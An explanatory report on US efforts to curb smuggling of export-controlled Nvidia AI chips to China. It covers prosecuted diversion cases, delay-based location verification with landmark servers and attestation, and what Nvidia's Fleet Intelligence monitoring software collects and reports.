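# Nvidia's delay-based location software and the proposed US location mandate for exported AI chips

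## Why does Washington want to know where exported AI chips are?

Location verification of AI chips means checking where a chip is after export, either by on-site inspection or by computer measurement. The United States restricts sales of its most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there, often through other Asian countries. In response, members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer whose products are at the center of the known smuggling cases, has built monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence that can estimate which country a chip is running in.

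The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run large AI models. An export-controlled chip is an advanced chip, or a product containing one, that needs a US government license before anyone sends it to certain countries or buyers. The same model can therefore be legal in one shipment and illegal in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It introduced the main ones in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that their stated aim was to deny China computing power for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence and surveillance. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits,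 but the government lifted that restriction three months later.

Chinese AI developers have had good reason to want the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China were trained on Chinese chips. It also found 132 listings for export-controlled chips across three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers have little reason to hide, because reselling such chips is legal inside China.

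### From the chip designer to the data center

A chip can pass through several companies between Nvidia and the data center where it ends up. A server builder such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro puts the chips into machines. A distributor may buy the machines and pass them to a reseller, who sells them to the final customer. Some customers buy directly from the server builder or Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors but describe the resellers as a diffuse worldwide network of smaller firms.

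In January 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, placed a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for boards holding 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 GPUs, both export-controlled Nvidia models. He paid a $1.5 million deposit. Two days before that payment, another company, Fortune Global, had wired him the same amount, according to The Wire China. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, with the first 32 boards to come from Lenovo's distributor. On paper this was a sale to a buyer in Texas, but Hsu later pleaded guilty to smuggling.

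In principle, US export law still applies to chips after they leave the country, so a foreign reseller who ships a controlled chip to China without a license is also liable. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, they must ask questions when a deal raises red flags and may not avoid learning the answers. Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing a chip further requires access to a foreign company's records and perhaps its premises, which may be impractical without the foreign government's cooperation.

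The license applications and export filings in BIS's files list quantities and end users, so they show how much has shipped over time but not what is at a site today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of buyer, the data centers it has approved as "validated end users", but its general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventories.

BIS also lacks the staff to check on exported chips in person very often. In 2025, CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million and estimated that smugglers had probably made more than twice its annual export-enforcement budget from three reported cases. The administration has since requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut describes as a doubling of the export-control workforce.

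### Diversion, proved and alleged

Diversion means moving a chip to a country or user that its export authorization does not allow. It often runs through a host state, a country outside the United States where companies lawfully install exported chips. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are mentioned most often. CNAS models two routes. In the first, a shell company buys small lots from resellers and ships them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chip designers, and re-export part of the stock. The second route is presumably harder to spot, because the smugglers have a working data center to show visitors.

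A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia and uses them over the internet generally breaks no US export rule, provided end-use restrictions and sanctions lists don't bar it. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, nonetheless complained about remote access as well as smuggling at a hearing in December 2026, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Knowing where a chip is would not address his complaint about remote access.

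The firmest dollar figure for smuggling, $160 million, comes from the case of Hsu and Hao Global, who pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or attempted to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with falsified shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The figure includes attempted exports. Based on the plea deal, the research group Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, considerably fewer than $160 million would buy.

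Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that straw buyers obtained Nvidia GPUs by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no license. They also allege that Gong's workers, in American warehouses, replaced the Nvidia labels with labels naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN". If the allegations are accurate, BIS would have had no license application to examine.

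The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California server builder. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The alleged scheme, as the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets it out, went like this:

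1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro, posing as the end user.
2. Super Micro shipped them, often by way of Taiwan, to that company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China.

Press accounts usually give the size of the case as $2.5 billion, which is how much the Southeast Asian company spent at Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that about $510 million worth of goods went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, though they also allege that most of the company's orders ended up there.

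The defendants' alleged deception of inspectors has drawn the most attention. They are said to have filled rented warehouse space with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, when the real servers were already in China. Some of the dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

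On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine more people over illegal server exports, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

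In another case from March 2026, prosecutors accuse three men of using Thai companies as sham buyers for servers bound for China. One of their attempts, a $170 million order for 750 servers, fell through because of a seller's compliance checks.

### How much gets through

Court cases cover only the people who got caught. For the rest there are estimates, and they are rough.

The best-known figure came from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in the three months after Washington tightened controls that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The most widely offered chip was the B200, which is newer and more powerful than the H100. Adding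 this $1 billion to the Super Micro figure could count some machines twice, because the periods overlap and Super Micro servers feature repeatedly in the newspaper's account.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much AI computing capacity has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

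That range is wide because the estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. Epoch's researchers added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 units. They reduced that total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. To do this, they assumed a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They combined the result with a separate estimate, which multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each one handles.

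About nine-tenths of the listed allegations come from two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, and no court has yet ruled on the quantities in either. If the Megaspeed chips turn out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the estimate would fall noticeably.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown. That seems about right. The best available guess is that smuggled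 chips number on the order of hundreds of thousands.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that there was a problem. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News in Taipei on May 17, 2025 (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Part of his argument was that a Grace Blackwell system, then Nvidia's flagship, weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. He added that customers policed themselves because they wanted to keep buying.

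Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers had gone to China in the preceding few weeks. The servers' weight was no obstacle because they traveled as ordinary freight.

On December 3, 2026, Huang reversed himself under questioning by the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of smuggling into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had never knowingly sold to anyone diverting chips. He said the chips leaked "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

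Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 of them when it visited Megaspeed's sites, but could not establish where the other 50,000 or so were. Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia came to feel Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, though Huang said Nvidia still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

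### Trackers, and a check built into the chip

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to go to China. Reuters based the report, carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain. The sources said that BIS typically takes part and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may as well. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

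These trackers help investigators build a case against an existing suspect, but they are not useful for monitoring every chip abroad. Smugglers also know to look for them. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

Smugglers can peel off serial number stickers, so there is interest in an identifier they can't remove. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. In attestation, the chip uses that key to sign a statement of its identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and the recipient can verify the signature. A replica with the right sticker would fail this test because it has no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors first screen chips by serial number, then power them on and use attestation to confirm their identity.

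Attestation identifies the chip but not its location. To find the location, the leading proposals add landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. These servers send the chip a challenge over the network and time how long the signed reply takes to come back.

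## How can a signal's delay show where a chip is?

No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that comes back quickly must have come from nearby. Delay-based location verification uses the reply time measured by a landmark server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server. Some sources call the method ping-based, after the short "ping" messages that network engineers send to measure delay.

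More precise methods than timing exist, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for timing in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, puts the precision of GPS at roughly 3 to 100 meters, and that of locating a device by nearby cell towers or wifi routers at 50 to 500 meters in most cities. Timing over the internet narrows a position only to somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km. But a chip that uses GPS calculates and reports its own position, and equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signal. With timing, the verifier makes the measurement instead of relying on the chip to report its position. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that GPS signals also often fail to get through data center walls.

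After comparing the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, CSET also rates timing as more robust than other ways of geolocating a chip. It would use physical inspections to follow up leads.

### The exchange, step by step

The manufacturer issues a certificate to match each chip's secret key, and anyone can use it to check the chip's signatures. The exchange then goes like this:

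1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and records the time.
2. The number reaches the machine that houses the chip, and that machine's CPU (its general-purpose processor) passes it on.
3. The chip signs the number with its built-in key.
4. The CPU sends the signed number back to the landmark.
5. The landmark records the time of arrival and checks the signature against the certificate.

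The time between sending and receiving is the round-trip time, and it limits how far away the chip can be.

If the landmark sent the same number every day, a smuggler could record the chip's signed reply once, leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to replay it, and ship the chip to China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes this attack and adds that the numbers must also be unpredictable, because otherwise the smuggler could have the chip answer them in advance.

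An undated technical plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report and adds some engineering detail. Most AI chips can't run the network protocol themselves, so the CPU runs it for them. The CPU must only pass messages along, because if it could copy the chip's key, or use the key from a distance, the chip could be somewhere else. Newer products that package a CPU and GPU together reduce this risk by limiting the distance between the two.

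Under the plan, each landmark repeats the measurement, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest result. The shortest time is the most informative because congestion can lengthen a trip, but nothing can shorten it below the physical minimum. The measurement uses only the landmark's clock, so tampering with the clock on the chip's side doesn't affect it.

The method requires some cooperation from the chip's owner. Firewalls typically block outside pings, so the owner has to let the landmarks' pings through. The chip also has to be running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives no information about a chip in transit or in a warehouse.

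### From time to distance

Call the round-trip time *t*, the signal speed *s* and the straight-line distance between landmark and chip *d*. In time *t* the signal can cover at most *s × t*. It has to get to the chip and back, so it covers at least *2d*. Therefore

*2d ≤ s × t*, which means *d ≤ s × t / 2*.

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 150 km to the maximum distance at which the chip could be. Glass slows light by about a third, so a signal in ordinary optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, and each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km.

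The 150 km figure is a strict limit because nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, but the 100 km figure assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Microwave links and lasers between satellites carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. If a chip's owner used such a link for most of the route, the reply could arrive sooner than fiber allows, and the chip would be farther away than the fiber formula implies.

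Published work does not always distinguish between the two. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use two-thirds of light speed and call the resulting limit conservative. That is reasonable for public internet traffic, which is usually slower still, but the limit is not guaranteed to hold if someone builds a faster line. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an article on the forum LessWrong, is stricter and divides the round-trip distance to the export-control boundary by 300 km per millisecond to get the longest acceptable reply time.

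### A landmark in Singapore

Leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, the part of China nearest to Singapore is the southern tip of Hainan, about 1,970 km away. A landmark in Singapore could draw the following conclusions from a chip's reply:

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at light speed in vacuum | Maximum distance in fiber | Is China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km | Yes |
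| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal traveled in fiber |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | No |

If a reply takes 4 ms, the chip could be in Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia or part of Indonesia, but not in China. If it takes 15 ms, the strict limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, includes Hainan and just reaches the Chinese mainland, while the fiber limit ends almost 500 km short of Hainan. The longest reply time that rules out China is about 13 ms at the vacuum speed and just under 20 ms in fiber.

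Ruling out China is much easier than confirming that the chip is in Singapore. The Malaysian state of Johor is about a kilometer away across the water, and a kilometer of fiber adds about a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, which is too little for any realistic measurement over the internet to detect.

A single landmark can't serve the whole region, either. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so a challenge and its reply would take more than 14 ms even over a perfectly straight fiber cable. An honest operator's data center in Bangkok would therefore miss the strict 13 ms cutoff no matter how good its connection was. A landmark in Bangkok would solve the problem. Yunnan province, the nearest part of China, is about 830 km away, so any reply within 5.5 ms would rule out China, and a chip elsewhere in the city should easily reply in that time.

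### Why a slow reply proves little

A chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, the network is congested, or the owner is holding the reply back.

If the landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 60 ms, the strict limit is 9,000 km, which covers all of China and every country in Southeast Asia. A chip in Shanghai could produce that reading, and so could one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection. The test can rule out China if the reply comes quickly enough, but a long delay doesn't prove that the chip is there.

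A slow reply may still be worth following up. If an owner deliberately delays replies, the area where the chip could be grows and might span the globe, which AI Frontiers suggests regulators could treat as a red flag. IAPS proposes watching for changes in the delay. If a chip has replied in about the same time for months and the time suddenly jumps, someone may have moved it, although a change in the data center's connection would have the same effect. For this reason, the technical plan would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the odd readings persist.

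### Using several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement defines a circle on the map, centered on the landmark, with the maximum distance as its radius. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. That area is never larger than the smallest circle and can be much smaller.

How much this helps depends on where the landmarks are. Alpay and Alpay measured the network delay to several rented GPU machines and checked whether the circles were consistent with the location the provider claimed. They also checked decoy locations, which the circles should rule out.

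In one run, the provider claimed a site in Sofia, and 30 landmarks produced usable times. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was small enough to rule out nine decoys, including Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik. The paper describes the result as accurate only to the scale of a continent. The test used a type of ping that networks handle at low priority, which made the circles larger than necessary.

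They got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices. For a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, 169 of these probes responded, and the measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center. The closest probe had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which means the machine was within 79 km of it at fiber speed, or about 120 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. A machine with an older Nvidia chip, the V100, could only be placed within 270 km, even though almost as many probes (167) were used. The main difference was that the V100 had no probe so close by, and the tightest limit from any single probe was 298 km.

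In the B200 run, one of the probes used as landmarks reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible because its registered location was too far away. The probe was presumably not where its operator had said it was. The researchers discarded it, which was easy because they had 168 others to compare it against. With only three or four landmarks, one wrong address could badly distort the location estimate.

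Alpay and Alpay timed the network connection to the machine that housed the GPU. They did not use a signature from a key inside the chip, so their times don't include the delay that signing would add.

For enforcement, the technical plan would put landmarks in the countries that import the most AI chips, with more near the borders of restricted countries. It would also connect the landmarks directly to the internet providers that the chips' owners use, because hosting a landmark on a cloud company's private network may add delay.

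### What blurs the measurement

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Cables follow coastlines and roads, and networks exchange traffic at a limited number of points. In places with less developed infrastructure, providers may send domestic traffic through another country. An extra 500 km of fiber in each direction adds 5 ms to the round trip, which increases the radius of the fiber circle by 500 km. The larger circle still contains the chip but locates it less precisely.

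The landmark's clock also keeps running while the chip signs the number. If the verifier treats the whole round-trip time as travel time, the limit is still valid but looser. At the strict speed, each millisecond of processing adds 150 km to the limit.

The verifier could subtract the usual signing time to get a tighter limit. But an owner might make the chip answer faster than usual, for instance by overclocking it, and the time saved could hide extra distance. Variable processing time causes a similar problem, since the verifier couldn't distinguish a small increase in travel time from ordinary variation in processing.

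Tee and Happel's proposal has an extreme version of this problem. They worry that an attacker with the right laboratory tools could extract a chip's key, so they propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect its timing. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, their program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, but each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, equivalent to 2,900 km in fiber, which is considerably more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Signing with a built-in key avoids this problem only if the chip signs quickly and takes about the same time each time.

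### A limit and a best guess

The strict limit usually overstates the distance by a lot. A common rule of thumb is that internet traffic effectively travels at four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, the strict circle's radius is more than twice the true distance to the chip.

Researchers who want a more useful number therefore estimate the distance from earlier measurements. In the method the technical plan recommends, the landmarks first ping each other. Their positions are known, so each ping pairs a delay with a true distance. The researchers use many such pairs to draw a curve that gives a likely maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the observations below it. They then combine the results from several landmarks to find the region where the chip probably is. Other methods produce a single most likely point.

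By the rule of thumb, the chip behind the 15 ms reply in Singapore is probably about 1,000 km away, well short of China, but the strict limit of 2,250 km does not exclude China. The rule of thumb would usually be closer to the truth, but it is based on ordinary internet traffic, and a smuggler may have a faster connection. IAPS gives the example of dark fiber, cable already in the ground but not in regular use. A private line over dark fiber avoids the congestion and routing delays of the public internet. If the line were straight enough, a chip 1,500 km away could reply in 15 ms and appear to be only 1,000 km away.

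The strict limit is safe from this trick because it already assumes the fastest signal that physics permits. Forwarded traffic can mislead either kind of measurement, for example by taking a detour or by letting another machine answer in the chip's place. A best guess seems good enough for deciding which chips to investigate, but a regulator needs the strict limit to state that a chip cannot be in China.

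### Tests and accuracy figures

At least one group has tried the method on export-controlled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia H100 chips. The landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. This suggests that a landmark network would not need purpose-built sites. Avellar and Grunewald also mention an H100 prototype and call it "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, refers to "working prototypes" on the same chip.

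All three accounts omit who ran the tests, how far the chips were from the landmarks and how large the error was. The demonstration is therefore reasonable evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not for any particular accuracy figure.

The accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary computers. The technical plan cites VerLoc, a 2022 system by Kohls and Diaz, for a median error under 100 km in a European test with 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) located machines to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area tested, with a focus on the United States. According to the technical plan, that study used 450 landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km) for AI chips but describes no test behind it.

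A median error under 100 km means up to half of the estimates could be off by more than that. Europe and the United States also have unusually dense networks, but the smuggling cases mostly involve Southeast Asia. According to the technical plan, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

Whether 100 km is good enough depends on how far the chip is from a restricted country. It is more than enough for Singapore or Malaysia, which are far from China. Taiwan is much harder because the strait between it and the Chinese mainland is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on Taiwan's coast there would need a reply in under 0.9 ms to strictly rule out the mainland. The plan recommends especially dense landmarks there and along the border between the two Koreas. For data centers close to a restricted country, it suggests adding satellite positioning with signed signals,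 which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS but would require the owner to install an antenna.

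## What does Nvidia's software measure and report?

Reuters revealed Nvidia's location software in a December 2025 story that described a delay measurement. Nvidia's announcement that month did not mention delay. Nvidia has since released the product, and its detailed documentation does not mention the measurement either.

### Two accounts from December 2025

Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip is running in. According to The Standard's version of the story, Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately over the preceding months but had not released it. Customers would be able to install it as an optional update. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) dates the news to December 10.

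An unnamed Nvidia official, who provided much of the technical detail, said the company had built the software so that customers could track the performance of large fleets of chips. The official said it would also use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to roughly estimate a chip's location. This would be about as accurate as other internet-based services, according to the official, who gave no figure in kilometers.

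According to Reuters's other sources, the software would use the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and let outsiders verify a chip's state, a process called attestation. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, because Blackwell has more security features for attestation than the Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was still looking at options for those two.

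In its own post, Nvidia introduced an opt-in service for monitoring GPU usage, configuration and errors. Operators could use it to catch power spikes, overheating and failing parts. The software would be read-only, so it could not change how a GPU runs. The post's only reference to location is the compute zone, a label that groups machines at the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia also states in the post that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

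The two accounts almost certainly describe the same product, because the statement Nvidia gave Reuters also describes an agent that customers install to monitor the health and inventory of a GPU fleet. The accounts don't contradict each other, because software can time a network reply without tracking hardware in the chip. The denial would be true even if the delay feature works exactly as the official described. Nvidia also had reason to choose its words carefully, since China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned it about backdoors.

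Some coverage merged the two accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* put location tracking in the headline of an article about the fleet-monitoring service. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, was more careful and noted that Nvidia officially presented the capability as a way for large cloud companies to manage their fleets. Nvidia's product page from that period, when the service was still called GPU Health, describes attestation but not location.

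### Joining and leaving

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data center GPUs. Nvidia developed it with feedback from early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

Fleet Intelligence has two parts. The agent is a small program that runs on each server and collects data. Nvidia runs the service, which stores the data and displays it on a dashboard. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can inspect what it collects. Nvidia has not described the service as open source.

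Nvidia's *Usage* page and Nvidia's *Inventory* page describe how an operator enrolls a machine:

1. The operator installs the agent on the server.
2. On Nvidia's website, the operator creates an enrollment token, which works like a temporary password.
3. The operator runs an enrollment command with the token. The command can also include a compute zone and a node group, which is a label for a cluster of similar machines.
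4. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU and recent enough software. The operator can override a failed check.
5. The agent exchanges the token for a second credential, which it uses to send data to Nvidia.
6. The machine appears in the online inventory, usually within five minutes.

One command unenrolls the agent by deleting its credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers. The agent then sends nothing until someone enrolls it again. It also has an offline mode for sites without network access, in which it writes its data to local files for a set period.

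These are ordinary features for a voluntary monitoring tool, but they matter more now that Nvidia requires neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported the requirement on November 30. The purpose is to prove where the GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

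When a machine stops reporting, the service marks it as offline and records when it last checked in. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe an option to remove offline machines automatically. This option is off by default, and removed machines still appear in inventory reports. The records can therefore show that a server stopped reporting in June, but not whether it broke down, went into storage or left the country. A server that nobody enrolled would not appear in the records.

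### What the agent sends

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items that describe each machine, including its network name, public and private IP addresses, operating system and driver versions, and the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks. The agent also sends a stream of readings on temperature, power, clock speeds, memory errors and traffic between GPUs.

Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine, so the data should not include a customer's models or files. The readings could still give clues about the kind of work a customer is doing. Some show how busy particular arithmetic circuits are, and Nvidia recommends one of these for analyzing quantized inference, which means running a trained model with less precise numbers to save computing power.

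Operators can change most of the schedule. The defaults below come from Nvidia's *Configuration* page, except the last, which is in the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

| Task | Default | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Send health data to Nvidia | Every minute | Any interval from 1 second to 24 hours |
| Update the inventory | Every hour | Any interval from 5 minutes up, or off |
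| Run attestation | Every 24 hours | Any interval from 5 minutes up, or off |
| Keep data on the server itself | 24 hours | Any period from 1 minute up |
| Keep data in Nvidia's service | 365 days | The retention period |

Nvidia also gathers anonymous data on faults across all its customers, which it plans to use to predict failures.

By November 2026, Nvidia's software could also collect data through a server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the machine remotely. Records collected this way have no public or private IP address, according to Nvidia's *Get nodes overview and states* page, so any location estimate that relies on the IP address would need to get it from another source.

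### The daily integrity check

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to check whether each GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. By default it does so once a day, and an operator can also start a check at any time. Nvidia describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's current state.
2. The GPU signs them with a key and certificate that trace back to Nvidia.
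3. The signed evidence goes to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware.
5. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail and displays it in the inventory.

The result also includes a nonce (a number used only once, to block replayed answers) and a check of whether the nonce in the GPU's evidence matches the expected one.

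Not every chip that Fleet Intelligence can monitor supports this check:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's generation after Blackwell | Yes | Yes |

The lack of attestation for Hopper chips matters most, because the chips in the Hao Global case were H100s and H200s. If those chips were enrolled today, the service would list their serial numbers, but it would rely on software that the operator controls, without a signature from the chip. The release notes through version 1.9 do not mention adding attestation for Hopper. This may be a limit of the product more than of the hardware, since the location test that Transformer reported used H100s. The check would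 work on newer smuggled chips, such as the B200s that the Financial Times found on sale in China, if someone enrolled them.

### Three kinds of location

"Location" in Fleet Intelligence could mean at least three different things, which deserve very different levels of trust. News coverage tends to treat them as one feature.

The **compute zone** is a label that the customer chooses. The user guide suggests data centers, states or countries as possible zones. Customers originally created zones on the dashboard, but since version 1.4.2 they set them through the agent. If they don't, the machine appears as "Unassigned". Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* page adds that each zone has a location and that customers can edit its GPS coordinates. These coordinates are whatever the customer enters, not readings from a GPS receiver.

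A zone can also be wrong without anyone lying. If an operator re-enrolls a machine without specifying a zone, the agent keeps the old one. A server that moved from Johor to Bangkok could stay labeled "Johor" indefinitely.

Websites commonly guess a visitor's location by looking up their public IP address in a database of which networks use which addresses. This is usually accurate for the country and less reliable for the city. The lookup finds the point where traffic enters the public internet, so anyone who routes traffic through another country can change the result.

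Fleet Intelligence has the input it would need to do this. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page shows that each machine's record can contain a city, country, region, latitude and longitude, along with a public IP address and a compute zone. However, Nvidia does not explain where the city and coordinates come from. The sample record places a machine in Baltimore, but its IP address belongs to a block reserved for examples, so looking it up can't show whether the location was derived from the address.

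An IP lookup is probably the simplest explanation for the location field, but Nvidia has not documented it. When Nvidia renamed several fields in version 1.9, it listed the location of a machine separately from the location of a compute zone, which suggests that the first is not always copied from the second. The agent's source code also has a function that takes a public IP address and returns information about the provider, according to Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026). That would identify a cloud company, though not necessarily a city. But Nvidia's stated reasons for collecting the public IP address are tracing, auditing and checking internet connectivity, and do not include finding the machine.

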